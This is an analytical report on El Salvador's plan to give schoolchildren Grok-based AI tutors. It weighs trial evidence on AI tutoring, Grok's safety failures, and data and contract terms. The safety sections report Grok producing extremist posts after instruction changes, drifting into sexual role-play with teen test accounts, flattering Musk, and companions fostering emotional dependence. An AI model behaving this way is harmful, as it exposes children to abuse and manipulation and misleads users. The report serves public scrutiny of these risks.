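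Periódico Equilibrium's *Todas las escuelas del país participarán en programa PISA en 2028* (2026) reports that the government will have every school in the country take part in a PISA programme in 2028. This is probably PISA for Schools, because the next main PISA round is due in 2029. Testing every school would settle the argument over how the ministry chose the 171 schools, and testing every eligible student would remove any bias from relying on volunteers. But if Bukele keeps to his timetable, every public school will have the Grok tutor by then, leaving no public schools without it for comparison.

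## What controlled trials of tutoring and learning software found

No published trial has measured what AI tutors add in Salvadoran schools, but researchers have run randomised trials of similar programmes, two of them in El Salvador. In such a trial, a gain of 0.2 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of a group of 100 past about eight others.

### Mathematics software and phone calls in El Salvador

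Both Salvadoran trials predate tutors built on language models. *The Relative Effectiveness of Teachers and Learning Software* (Büchel, Jakob and colleagues, 2021) compared software with extra teaching in 198 primary school classes in Morazán, a poor rural department. The researchers randomly chose which classes got two extra 90-minute mathematics lessons a week for about six months in 2018, and which of three kinds of lesson they got. One group had a certified teacher and no software. In the second, each child worked on Khan Academy exercises on a laptop, watched by a supervisor who was told not to help with the mathematics. The third had both the software and a certified teacher. The laptops stored all the material, so the lessons didn't depend on the schools' poor internet connections.

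Teachers without software raised mathematics scores by 0.15 standard deviations, software with a supervisor by 0.21, and software with a teacher by 0.24. These averages include children who did not attend, and attendance was only 59 percent. Büchel and colleagues estimate that attending all 46 lessons with the software would have raised scores by about 0.4 standard deviations, or a little over a year of normal progress in these schools.

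Supporters of AI tutors can take some encouragement from this, because an untrained supervisor with software did nearly as well as a certified teacher with software. Local teachers often struggled with the mathematics themselves. The median regular teacher correctly answered 44 percent of the questions on a test of the curriculum for grades two to six. But most of the gain came from the extra lessons. The software's advantage over a teacher was only 0.06 to 0.09, which could be due to chance. A tutor that replaces part of an ordinary lesson might therefore add much less than 0.2, although it would be competing with regular teachers, who knew less mathematics than the ones hired for the trial. (Two of the researchers were unpaid leaders of the charity that ran the lessons.)

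The second trial used human tutors and ordinary phones. The Inter-American Development Bank and the education ministry offered eight weekly 20-minute calls to half of 3,440 children aged 9 to 14 in three poor departments. The tutors sent problems by text message, started each child at the first operation the child had not mastered, such as subtraction, and asked for an adult to be present during the call. *Tutorías Remotas con Medios de Baja Tecnología para acelerar los aprendizajes* (Zoido, Flores and colleagues, 2022) found that the offer raised scores by 0.12 standard deviations on one mathematics test and 0.08 on another. The gains were about twice as large for children who took at least one call.

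The smaller figures are more useful to a government, which has to count the children who never take part. About half of the families in this trial took no calls, mostly because the tutors couldn't reach them. The programme was still good value, at $38 per student for less than three hours of tutoring. The children did not get better at adding fractions, which the calls didn't cover.

The bank later ran much the same programme in six other countries. *Remote Tutoring in Latin America* (Albornoz, Almeyda Torres and colleagues, 2025) reports an average gain of 0.20 across all seven. The gain was above 0.5 in Brazil and Paraguay but not statistically significant in Argentina, Guatemala and Peru. If eight phone calls can have such different results in neighbouring countries, a trial in Africa or Turkey is only a rough guide to El Salvador.

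### Tutors built on GPT-4 in Nigeria and Turkey

The World Bank tested a language model as a tutor in nine public schools in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. Students aged about 15 stayed after school for twelve 90-minute English sessions. Each pair of students shared a computer and used Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. A teacher gave them an opening prompt on a topic from the curriculum and walked around to keep them on task. The prompt was worded to make the chatbot act as a tutor instead of supplying answers. The control group had its normal classes and no extra sessions.

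*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of 0.31 standard deviations on the final test. That test included questions about AI and digital skills, which favored students who had just spent six weeks using a chatbot. The gain was 0.24 in English alone and 0.21 on the schools' own English exam, which covered the whole year.

Some of this gain probably came from 18 extra hours of English. Only 64 percent of the students offered the sessions and 50 percent of the control group took the final test, so the students who remained in the two groups may have differed in motivation. The gain remained positive after statistical corrections for the missing students, but leaving out one large school cut the overall effect to 0.16. That is still above the median effect of 0.10 across education trials in low- and middle-income countries, according to a review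 that De Simone and colleagues cite.

The Nigerian study's projection for a full school year is much less convincing. It assumes that every session adds as much as the one before, which puts the gain at 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations, depending on attendance. A gain of that size could explain the Salvadoran pilot's scores without any selection effect. But at the Nigerian rate of 0.031 per session, the 46 lessons in the Morazán trial should have produced a gain of 1.4, and the estimate for children who attended all 46 was about 0.4. The subject and software were different, but gains probably shrink as a programme goes on.

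The Turkish trial was less encouraging. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students practised and took an exam without books or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their textbooks and notes, others had a plain GPT-4 chat window, and a third group had a GPT-4 tutor. The tutor's prompt contained the correct solutions, common student mistakes, and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer.

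The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent, and the hint-giving tutor raised them by 127 percent. In the exam that followed, students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised with books, a loss of about 0.2 standard deviations. Students who had used the hint-giving tutor did about as well as the book group, so its safeguards prevented the loss but did not measurably improve learning over books.

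Students who used the plain chatbot did not realize they had learned less, and those who used the hint-giving tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam. Good scores inside the Salvadoran software, or enthusiastic students in a school visited by journalists, would therefore be poor evidence that students had learned more.

GPT-4 solved only about half of the practice problems correctly, but Bastani and colleagues concluded that its mistakes were not the main cause of the lower exam scores. Students were relying on it to do the work for them, and their most common message was "What is the answer?" Models have become far better at mathematics since then, so students are less likely to get wrong explanations, but copying the answer is also a more reliable way to finish the exercise.

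### New results in 2026

A trial in Sierra Leone produced better results. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools. For eight weeks, half the classes used Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly lessons, in a mode that mostly gives students guiding questions. The teacher set the goals, students worked in pairs, and the class then discussed what they learned. These sessions replaced ordinary lessons, so extra teaching time can't explain the result. Teachers in both groups also had the same training, which took less than a day.

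The gain was 0.26 standard deviations, but the margin of error runs from 0.03 (almost nothing) to 0.49 (a very large effect). Google was testing its own product, but it registered its plans in advance, and an outside organisation wrote and ran the tests.

Stronger students gained more in the trial. The estimated gain for a student who started one standard deviation below average was only about 0.06 standard deviations. Stronger and better-off students also gained more in Nigeria. These results weaken the argument that AI tutors will help children who are far behind the most. The older Salvadoran evidence weakens it less, because the exercises in Morazán worked about as well for weak students as for strong ones.

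Two trials with university students also found gains. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations on exams that students mostly took on paper, under supervision. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later. Students took both tests without AI.

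Most of the undergraduates who used AI had an ordinary chatbot with no safeguards, so their result seems to contradict the Turkish one. The results probably differ because the students asked for different things. The undergraduates mostly wanted explanations, and the gains faded among the few who had the chatbot write for them. They chose how to use it, so differences in motivation may be part of the reason. School exercises with a single correct answer make it much easier to skip the learning, and a Salvadoran 12-year-old solving equations is in much the same position as the Turkish students.

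The World Bank's trial in Peru should be the closest comparison for El Salvador, but it has no published learning results yet. *The Personalization Trap* (Lopez, Molina and Reyes, 2026), the trial's registered plan, describes a study of about 6,600 students aged 16 and 17 in 110 public schools in Lima. The researchers randomly assigned 44 schools to a standard AI mathematics tutor, 44 to a modified version and 22 to continue as normal. Students were to use the tutor during ordinary mathematics lessons from March to July 2026, supervised by their own teacher.

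The modified tutor makes students do more of the thinking. It starts each session with three problems and no hints. When a student makes a mistake, it asks the student what kind of mistake it was before showing a worked solution. It also has students find the error in a flawed solution to a type of problem they have already mastered. The most informative test is due in November and December, four to five months after students stop using the tutor, and should show whether either version produces lasting gains. Both tutored groups also get an AI career coach, so comparing them with normal schools will measure the combined effect of the tutor and the coach.

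In July the World Bank still called its own tutor's effect on learning "the central open question". It also said similar work was spreading to AI tutoring initiatives in El Salvador, so the Salvadoran programme is expanding before the Bank knows whether that tutor works.

### Few students use an optional tutor

In most of these trials, an adult had students use the tutor at a set time. Children seldom use one on their own. In *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, Susanna Loeb, who runs a tutoring research centre at Stanford University, says "the take-up is very low" for AI tutors and that no solid research shows AI tutoring working at scale in the United States. Google & Fab AI had modest expectations for Sierra Leone because voluntary use of new tools and programmes is often around 5 percent. With scheduled lessons, 69 percent of students there reached the planned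 12 hours.

Teachers can also be reluctant to use learning software. Many studies find that they under-use it or use it unevenly without direct oversight, according to the development research site VoxDev. Results then vary greatly between classrooms, depending largely on how much time students spend on work at the right level.

If a tutor raises test scores by 0.3 standard deviations for each student who uses it properly, but only one in 20 does, the average gain is 0.015, which is too small for any national test to detect. If half use it properly, the average gain is 0.15. Hours of use per student would be a much better measure of the Salvadoran rollout than the number of schools Bukele announces.

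### The gain El Salvador could expect

| Programme | Time offered | Extra to normal lessons? | Gain without help, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics software, El Salvador | 69 hours | Yes | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| Phone calls from human tutors, El Salvador | Under 3 hours | Yes | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| Copilot for English, Nigeria | 18 hours | Yes | 0.24 |
| Plain GPT-4 chatbot, Turkey | Part of 6 hours | No | About −0.2 |
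| Hint-giving GPT-4 tutor, Turkey | Part of 6 hours | No | About 0 |
| Gemini for mathematics, Sierra Leone | 12 hours | No | 0.26 |

A well-run programme could plausibly raise scores by 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations in its first year. If the standard deviation in El Salvador is 80 PISA points, that is 8 to 24 points. The pilot students scored 100 to 126 points above the national average, so even a 24-point gain would cover less than a quarter of that gap. The gain on PISA itself would probably be smaller, because most of the trials tested students on material they had just been taught.

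A gain of 16 points, in the middle of the range, would still equal most of a year of learning by the OECD's rule of thumb. Few education programmes could match that for a few dollars per student.

### Which conditions the Salvadoran programme meets

The pilot most clearly meets the condition of adult supervision, because students use the tutor alongside ordinary classes and a teacher has to log in. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a continually updated review of generative AI in mathematics teaching, concludes that such systems may help particularly when schools combine them with regular teaching or teacher-led activities. Judging from Morazán, the supervisors need not be experts, and the Nigerian teachers had only three days of training. Expansion therefore looks more feasible than if every school needed an excellent mathematics teacher.

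Students use the tutor in class, which suggests that schools set time aside for it, but the ministry hasn't published how many hours students get. It is unclear whether the Salvadoran tutors hold back answers. Kira's American product is designed to do so, but no supplier has published the instructions for the version in Salvadoran schools.

The Grok agreement guarantees none of these conditions. A school could receive tablets with Grok but no timetable, supervising adult or limit on Grok giving answers. Büchel and colleagues note that Peru had earlier handed out laptops under the One Laptop per Child programme, and they conclude from the evaluations that hardware alone has no educational value.

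No published randomised trial appears to have tested Grok as a tutor. The school trials described here used models from OpenAI and Google. The lack of a Grok trial would matter less if the Salvadoran tutor's instructions were public, because in Turkey the same OpenAI model lowered exam scores under one set of instructions but not under another. Grok would also have to keep following its instructions when students repeatedly demand the answer. The ministry could test this in a day by asking a few classes of teenagers to try to get answers out of it.

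## Whether Grok is safe for children

There is strong evidence that the consumer version of Grok is unsafe for children. That evidence applies less to a school tutor running on the same model, because some of Grok's worst failures came from features that no school would install. Other failures came from the model's behaviour or from how xAI manages it, and could recur in a classroom.

### The failures of 2025

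Grok's account on X began posting replies about "white genocide" on 14 May 2025, hours after an unauthorised change to its instructions. One was a reply to a question about a baseball player's salary. xAI promised to publish the instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, on 8 July, the same account praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk blamed users for manipulating it. Four days later, xAI explained more fully that a software update had restored old instructions telling Grok not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. As a result, Grok imitated extremists for about 16 hours. xAI apologised, removed the instructions and said the underlying model was not at fault. That is only partly reassuring, because a more robust model with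 the same instructions would probably have been rude without praising Hitler.

xAI deliberately added features that were unsuitable for children. TechCrunch's *‘Among the worst we’ve seen’* reports that the company introduced AI companions in July, including the anime character Ani, and an image generator with a "spicy mode" in August. Ani was meant for adults and steered conversations towards sex.

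When xAI and Bukele announced their agreement in December 2025, French authorities were already investigating "denialist claims" by Grok about Auschwitz, according to The Tico Times.

### Sexualised images of real people

The worst episode began within weeks of the Salvadoran announcement. In December 2025 xAI gave all users tools to generate and edit images, according to the Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). People used the tools to undress women and children in photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

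xAI first limited image generation to paying subscribers, on 9 January 2026. About a week later it announced a block on editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", which PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'* says covered subscribers too. The block did not work well. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation that found Grok still making sexualised images when users said that the subjects had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit fakes were still on the platform.

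xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, told the Associated Press in November that such material was "abhorrent" and that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool. But misuse was easy to foresee. According to Rankin, the Virginia lawsuit quotes published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

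A more serious allegation is that xAI reused abusive images from Grok to train the model further. It comes from a proposed class action in California, described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. No court has ruled on the claim. If it is true, xAI has poor control over its training data, which would matter for any product built on its models.

### Where the cases stand

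No regulator appears to have reached a final decision on Grok, and the cases mostly concern X and the images.

The European Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its network (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). X may find it hard to show that it did. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

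Ofcom, the British regulator, originally included X's duties to protect children in its case. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that Ofcom set those duties aside in October and made no findings on them. Ofcom had identified that accounts without age checks could sometimes reach pornography on X, but X fixed this fault, which had no direct connection to the Grok reports.

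Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) is investigating the use of personal data, including children's, in the sexualised images. The Journal's *Ireland's data watchdog opens inquiry into X over AI-generated sexualised images* mentions a similar investigation by Britain's Information Commissioner. In the United States, Virginia and Oregon are suing under consumer protection law. Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent sexualised images of people without their consent.

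| Authority | Start | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, United Kingdom | 12 January 2026 | Open, now limited to illegal content |
| California attorney general | 14 January 2026 | No known outcome |
| European Commission | 26 January 2026 | Undecided |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | 16 February 2026 | No known outcome |
| Information Commissioner, United Kingdom | By February 2026 | No known outcome |
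| Virginia and Oregon attorneys general | 23 November 2026 | Lawsuits just filed |

Malaysia and Indonesia acted faster, announcing temporary bans in January. Musk responded to the British case by saying that the government wanted to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026).

Even a ruling against X would not show whether a school tutor is safe. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the British law doesn't cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and can't produce pornography. A sensible school tutor would meet that description. Regulators are therefore punishing, or trying to punish, faults that a school can mostly avoid, and nobody in these cases is checking the product that Salvadoran children would use.

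### What Common Sense Media found

The most useful evidence on children comes from Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), which rated Grok's overall risk "unacceptable". From November 2025 to 22 January 2026, its testers used Grok's mobile app, its website and its account on X, with test accounts for ages 13 to 17. They tried text, voice, images, video and companions, with Kids Mode on and off, and avoided tricks that most teenagers wouldn't know.

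Much of this happened because Grok failed to recognise children. The website didn't ask for an age, and the app accepted whatever birth date the user entered. Grok also ignored obvious clues, such as mentions of homework and teachers. A teenager could therefore reach the sexual companions and "conspiracy mode" with almost no effort.

The results from accounts with an honest age and Kids Mode on are more worrying for schools. With the age set to 14, Grok told a demeaning joke about obese people and used language that minimised sexual assault. "Good Rudi", the red panda companion for younger users, started harmless but moved into sexual role-play in long conversations.

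Grok also handled distress badly. It suggested ADHD, mania or anxiety to a 14-year-old test account that had reported being bored and easily annoyed. When testers said they didn't want to talk to adults about their mental health, it agreed with them. It directed users toward help only after the most explicit statements about self-harm.

The assessment is limited evidence about El Salvador's project. It mostly gives examples, so a ministry can't use it to calculate how often a child would get a harmful reply. It also did not test a school product, and xAI has since released new models, including Grok 4.5 and 4.6. Those models may behave better, but a school should ask for tests that show it.

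Other companies' chatbots have also done poorly, though usually not as badly as Grok. TechCrunch's *Google Gemini dubbed ‘high risk’ for kids and teens* reports that Common Sense Media rated Google's Gemini "high risk", including the versions for children under 13 and for teenagers, which seemed to be the adult product with extra safety features. Gemini did at least tell children clearly that it was a computer and not a friend. At the time, the organisation rated ChatGPT a moderate risk and Meta's chatbot unacceptable.

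Grok also came last in a comparison published in January 2026 by the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism. The league tested how well six leading models recognised and countered antisemitic and extremist claims. Grok scored 21 out of 100, and the best model scored 80. The test covered only one kind of content, but the result makes it seem less likely that the July 2025 episode was a one-off caused by a bad update.

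### xAI's age rules and its versions for children

When Common Sense Media tested Grok, xAI's terms required users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they were under 18. The terms also warned that the service might include coarse language, sexual situations or violence. Common Sense Media's *Grok by xAI* advises parents not to let anyone under 18 use it.

A minimum age of 13 is hard to reconcile with Musk's promise of Grok for "every student", so the school version needs either separate terms or an age limit that nobody has announced. A company can reasonably set different rules for a supervised school product, but it should be able to explain why that product is suitable for an eight-year-old.

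Kids Mode was the closest thing Grok had to a children's version. Parents could turn it on in the mobile app but not on the website or on X, and xAI doesn't appear to have published how it works. Users who gave an age under 18 in the app got the default chat, voice modes for stories and trivia, and Good Rudi. Parents could not set content limits or get alerts about worrying conversations. OpenAI, by comparison, has introduced parental controls and a system that estimates whether a user is under 18.

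In July 2025 Musk also said xAI would make "Baby Grok", an app for children. Common Sense Media's testing, which ended six months later, did not include such an app.

### Which failures could reach a classroom

A school tutor has several layers of protection: the model, the developers' instructions, the filters, the accounts that determine which features a child can open, and the teachers who supervise. If one layer fails, another may catch the problem.

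| Past failure | Where it mainly arose | Risk in a school tutor |
|---|---|---|
| "White genocide" replies | Instructions | Real, if xAI can change them alone |
| Antisemitic posts | Instructions, with posts from X as input | Lower without X, but the model was easy to lead |
| Sexualised images of real people | Image tools, instructions and filters | Very low if the tutor can't edit photos |
| Teenagers using adult companions | Accounts | Low with school accounts |
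| Harmful replies in Kids Mode | Model, instructions or filters | Real |
| Bad responses to distress | Model and filters | Real |

Supporters are right that the tool behind Grok's worst scandal, which edits photographs of people, is the easiest problem to keep out of schools. A mathematics tutor does not need it, and removing it is safer than trying to filter what it produces. School accounts can also take students' ages from the enrolment list.

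School accounts would not have prevented the failures in Kids Mode, because the testers had already given the right age. Good Rudi, the most relevant example, was instructed to be a children's storyteller but followed its instructions less and less as the conversation went on. A tutor also has to keep following its instructions through a long session, often with a bored teenager who is trying to make it misbehave. Starting a new conversation for each exercise and resending the instructions with every message would both help.

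The failures of May and July 2025 came from poor control over changes to Grok. In both cases, a few lines of text altered its behaviour within hours, and the promises xAI made after the first failure did not prevent the second. The same could happen to a tutor if xAI's staff can edit its instructions without the ministry's approval. El Salvador could prevent this by controlling the instructions itself and testing each new version before students see it.

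Filters matter more as the number of children grows. Suppose a million students each get 20 replies a day, and one reply in 100,000 is seriously harmful. Grok would then produce 200 harmful replies a day. Filters that caught 95 percent of them would still miss ten a day, or 2,000 in a 200-day school year. These rates are invented, but they show why a successful demonstration in one classroom is poor evidence of safety. A tester who read 1,000 replies would have about a 1 percent chance of seeing a harmful one.

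Teachers also need the software to flag the few replies that need their attention. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 1,000, each of the 5,000 schools would get about four false alarms a day, which is manageable. Estrategia & Negocios mentions real-time tracking of learning, but it is unclear whether a teacher would get an alert if a student wrote about self-harm, or whether the school would have anyone trained to respond.

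### Confident mistakes

Wrong answers are less shocking than sexual content, but more children will get them. If a tutor is wrong in 1 percent of its explanations and a student reads 20 a day, the student gets an average of one wrong explanation every school week. The student usually can't tell which explanation is wrong, because a language model's mistakes tend to read as fluently as its correct answers.

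Mistakes in mathematics are quickly becoming less of a problem, because models are now very good at school exercises and separate software can check the arithmetic. Mistakes are more likely in subjects where the tutor has less text to draw on, such as the history of a Salvadoran town or the exact wording of a national textbook. Giving the model the relevant pages with each question reduces these errors.

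An AI tutor may give one child a wrong explanation and the next a correct one, so a teacher who finds a mistake can't simply warn the others. The best defence is a button for students and teachers to report an answer, and someone at the ministry to read the reports.

Grok has also given false information that had little to do with gaps in its knowledge. Common Sense Media's testers got replies that supported false claims about vaccines, the moon landing and the attacks of 11 September 2001. *‘Grok’ Chatbot Is Bad for Kids, Review Finds* (Klein, 2026) includes a reply in which Grok argued that the "department of education" deliberately trains teachers to deceive students. That reply came from conspiracy mode, which a school can leave out. But Common Sense Media also found that Grok rejected conspiracy theories more firmly in the app and on the website than on X, so its accuracy depends partly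 on how xAI has set it up.

### Slanted answers and Musk's views

Grok has sometimes followed the opinions of its owner, Elon Musk. In July 2025 the British programmer Simon Willison asked Grok 4, then the newest model, which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Before answering, it searched X for what Musk had posted about it. The instructions Willison could see had not told it to do so. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and so looked for its maker's views. The company changed the instructions to stop this.

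Musk has also tried to change Grok's politics, after complaining that it repeated what he called legacy media. In September 2025 *The New York Times* published tests that put the same political questions to Grok under successive versions of its instructions. By July, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues. Musk can therefore influence the answers, but not very precisely, and many of Grok's public answers have contradicted him.

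In November 2025 the influence looked more like flattery. Grok's answers described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, and Musk blamed users for manipulating it. The example is silly, but Musk is a party to the school project, and a student could easily ask the tutor about him.

The material the tutor consults could also slant its answers. The Tico Times mentions research on Grokipedia, Musk's AI-written encyclopedia, that found thousands of citations to "questionable" and "problematic" sources, especially on politicians and controversial political topics. A tutor that looked up history in Grokipedia would be less reliable than one that used the ministry's textbooks, although the textbooks also reflect political views.

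Grok's political slant would matter most in history and civics, where a 12-year-old might ask whether the state of emergency is fair or whether bitcoin was a good idea. Other companies' models are not neutral either. The case against Grok is that its owner has announced changes to its politics and made them quickly, sometimes within a day of disliking an answer.

### Emotional dependence

Children can become attached to a chatbot that is always available and never impatient. Common Sense Media found that Grok's companions encouraged this attachment by sending notifications to bring users back, rewarding daily use with "streaks", and comparing themselves favourably with users' real friends. When testers using teenage accounts described troubling feelings, the companions offered more companionship instead of suggesting they talk to a parent or counsellor.

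A tutor doesn't need any of these features, but it may pick up milder versions of them. Learning apps often use streaks to get children to practise, and a tutor's patience makes it both helpful and easy to confide in. In their joint release, xAI and the Salvadoran government described Grok as an "AI companion". They should decide whether they want a tutor or a companion, because the designs conflict. A good tutor ends the session when the exercise is finished and sends a child with a personal problem to an adult.

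Using the tutor in class reduces the danger, since the tablet stays at school and the teacher is nearby. The danger would grow if students could take the tutor home and talk to it at night. The government has not said publicly whether students can use it outside lessons.

### The reply that a tutor is a different product

Supporters can argue that a school tutor shouldn't be judged by a consumer chatbot built on the same model. They are partly right, because design matters a great deal. Khanmigo, which was built on a general-purpose OpenAI model, got good marks from Common Sense Media. In the Turkish trial, changing the instructions was enough to turn a harmful chatbot into a roughly neutral one.

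Gemini's versions for children show that a child-friendly label and some extra protections don't always make a chatbot safe for them. Kids Mode is a worse sign for xAI because it was the company's own attempt to make Grok suitable for young users, and it failed in the everyday conversations it was supposed to handle.

xAI has published very little to show that the school tutor is better. Its announcement promised a "focus on local contexts, safety, and human-centered impact", and the joint release promised safety frameworks. Neither text describes the tutor's filters, its age limits or the tests it has to pass. The burden of proof should be on the supplier here, since parents can't inspect the product and the consumer version failed. A convincing set of evidence would include the tutor's instructions, its error rates in Spanish at each age, and the results of tests by people whom xAI doesn't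 pay.

Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs could help make Grok safer for children if one of them controls the accounts, filters and teachers' screens, because its experience with schools would then matter more than xAI's. No public document shows that the companies have divided the work this way.

### Age limits elsewhere

New York City's school system is nearly the same size as El Salvador's, but the city is restricting students' use of AI. Its public schools have about 900,000 students, and the city is introducing a one-year moratorium on generative AI tools for students through eighth grade, when they are 13 or 14, according to Bitcoin News. Some high school students will be able to use selected tools under a teacher's supervision. The city is banning companion chatbots in every grade, but teachers can still use AI to plan lessons.

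| Place or body | Limit for students |
|---|---|
| New York City | None through eighth grade for one year, then selected tools with supervision |
| Estonia | Started with tenth and eleventh grades |
| UNESCO guidance | 13 |
| xAI's consumer terms, January 2026 | 13, with a parent's permission until 18 |
| El Salvador | No limit announced |

If El Salvador copied New York's rule, perhaps a quarter of the million students could use the tutor. The project would serve teenagers, and the younger children who most need help with reading and arithmetic would have to wait.

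Mayor Zohran Mamdani presented the moratorium as part of a review, prompted partly by parents and teachers who worry that students will stop thinking for themselves. It isn't evidence that AI tutors harm younger children, and it applies to every supplier, including those with much better safety records than xAI. New York can also wait more easily than El Salvador, because a child there is more likely to have a qualified teacher for each grade. A Salvadoran child in a one-teacher school may lose more from a year without the tutor.

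That is a good argument for starting younger in El Salvador, but not for starting without an age limit. The ministry could allow supervised use from about age ten in mathematics, where mistakes are rare and easy to check, and keep open-ended conversation for older students. Younger children could use exercises and recorded explanations that a person has approved. The model would choose the next one but not write any text. This would keep much of the personalisation and remove most of the risks from text that Grok generates.

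### Incidents in Salvadoran schools

No harmful incident involving Grok or another AI tutor in a Salvadoran public school appears to have become public. This is mildly encouraging, because more than 1,000 schools are supposed to have AI tutors and a shocking screenshot would spread quickly.

It is weak evidence about Grok, though, because possibly few of those schools are using it, and many incidents would stay out of the news. The government has not announced a public register of incidents or a phone number for parents to call. Either would cost very little to set up before the tutor reaches the other 4,000 schools.

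## Who controls the data, the contract and the lessons

Tutoring software adapts to a child using a record of exercises that includes the answers, the number of attempts, the hints and the seconds each one took. The record also holds the software's inferences about the child, such as "guesses when tired" or "a year behind in fractions". El Salvador in English describes the AI in the reformed schools as providing "continuous monitoring of student progress", which could be very useful to a teacher with 30 students.

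Free conversation is more sensitive. A tutor might ask a 12-year-old why she didn't finish an exercise, and she might answer that the police took her father, or that her brother is hiding from them. In most countries, a school counsellor would handle this. El Salvador's state of emergency suspends the constitutional right to private communications, and human rights groups say the police have arrested many people on weak evidence. The police are not publicly known to have asked for any student's conversations. But a child's answer could incriminate a relative, and no published rule for the tutors bars the police from using it.

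Storage costs would not force anyone to delete the conversations. If a million students each exchanged 20 messages a day with the tutor for a 200-day school year, they would produce four billion messages. At two kilobytes each, that is about eight terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. The small size would also make the conversations easy for a thief or a careless employee to copy.

Who holds the students' records depends on how the suppliers have divided the work. If the ministry, Kira Learning or I Hate Flying Bugs runs the platform and Grok only writes the replies, that operator would hold far more data about each child than xAI, which might receive only a few lines of text and a code number. If students use the Grok chatbot directly, xAI would hold nearly all the data.

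### What xAI's standard terms would allow

xAI publishes the terms it offers to business customers. The latest version, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dates from 27 October. (SpaceXSI is short for SpaceX Super Intelligence, xAI's new legal name. In May, under xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the contracting party was still X.AI LLC.) A government can negotiate its own contract, so these terms may not govern the Salvadoran schools, but they are a fair guide to what El Salvador would have if it had not bargained for anything better.

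xAI promises not to use what customers and their users type, or Grok's replies, to train AI models or develop new products. That promise is "subject to disclosures to Customer and Customer-controlled user settings", so a ministry official could presumably weaken the protection by changing a setting.

SpaceXSI's (2026) data processing addendum to the terms allows customers to send personal data only through a "zero data retention" service. The company deletes its copy when it delivers the reply, or within an hour at most, and keeps no logs or backups.

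These terms are hard to reconcile with the December 2025 agreement, when xAI promised that the project would generate new "datasets" for classrooms around the world. Under the standard terms, xAI would not have students' conversations, so it could not build such a dataset from them. Either the datasets will contain something else, such as teacher-written exercises, or the ministry will supply the conversations from its own copies, or the two parties have agreed to special terms. Parents would want to know if either of the last two is true.

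Removing names would not fully protect students' privacy. In a one-teacher school, a child's grade, sex and village may be enough to identify her. Children also mention their friends and families in what they write.

Zero retention would also prevent xAI from looking up a dangerous reply that Grok had given a child. To investigate, the ministry would have to keep the conversations itself, and it would then have to protect them. Its record-keeping is poor. El Salvador Now's *Computers failed to curb dropout rates* (2026) reports that independent auditors of an earlier programme that gave students computers could not verify the delivery of thousands of publicly funded devices, partly because the ministry lacked records. Global Voices adds that hackers broke into government institutions several times in 2024, and mentions the use of Pegasus spyware to track Salvadoran journalists. Salvadoran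 families may therefore worry more about a copy held by the ministry than about one held by xAI.

Other standard terms would leave the ministry with most of the risk.

| Standard term, October 2026 | Likely effect on a school tutor |
|---|---|
| The terms are for users aged 18 or over | Children would need different terms, or the ministry would have to show that the rule doesn't cover students using its own platform |
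| For most claims, the company owes at most the previous 12 months' fees | If Grok is free, the limit is zero |
| The customer covers claims over products it builds on Grok | If a parent sued xAI over the tutor, the ministry might have to pay |
| Prices, terms and performance information are confidential | The ministry might need xAI's permission to publish Grok's error rates |
| The company owns what it develops under the contract, and customers' suggestions | xAI would own improvements that Salvadoran teachers proposed |
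| Texas law applies, in the courts of Wichita County | A dispute about a school in Morazán would go to a court in Texas |

Such terms are common in business software, where the customer is usually a company with lawyers and a choice of suppliers. They are poorly suited to children, and to a "co-developed" system, in which a partner would normally expect to own part of the result.

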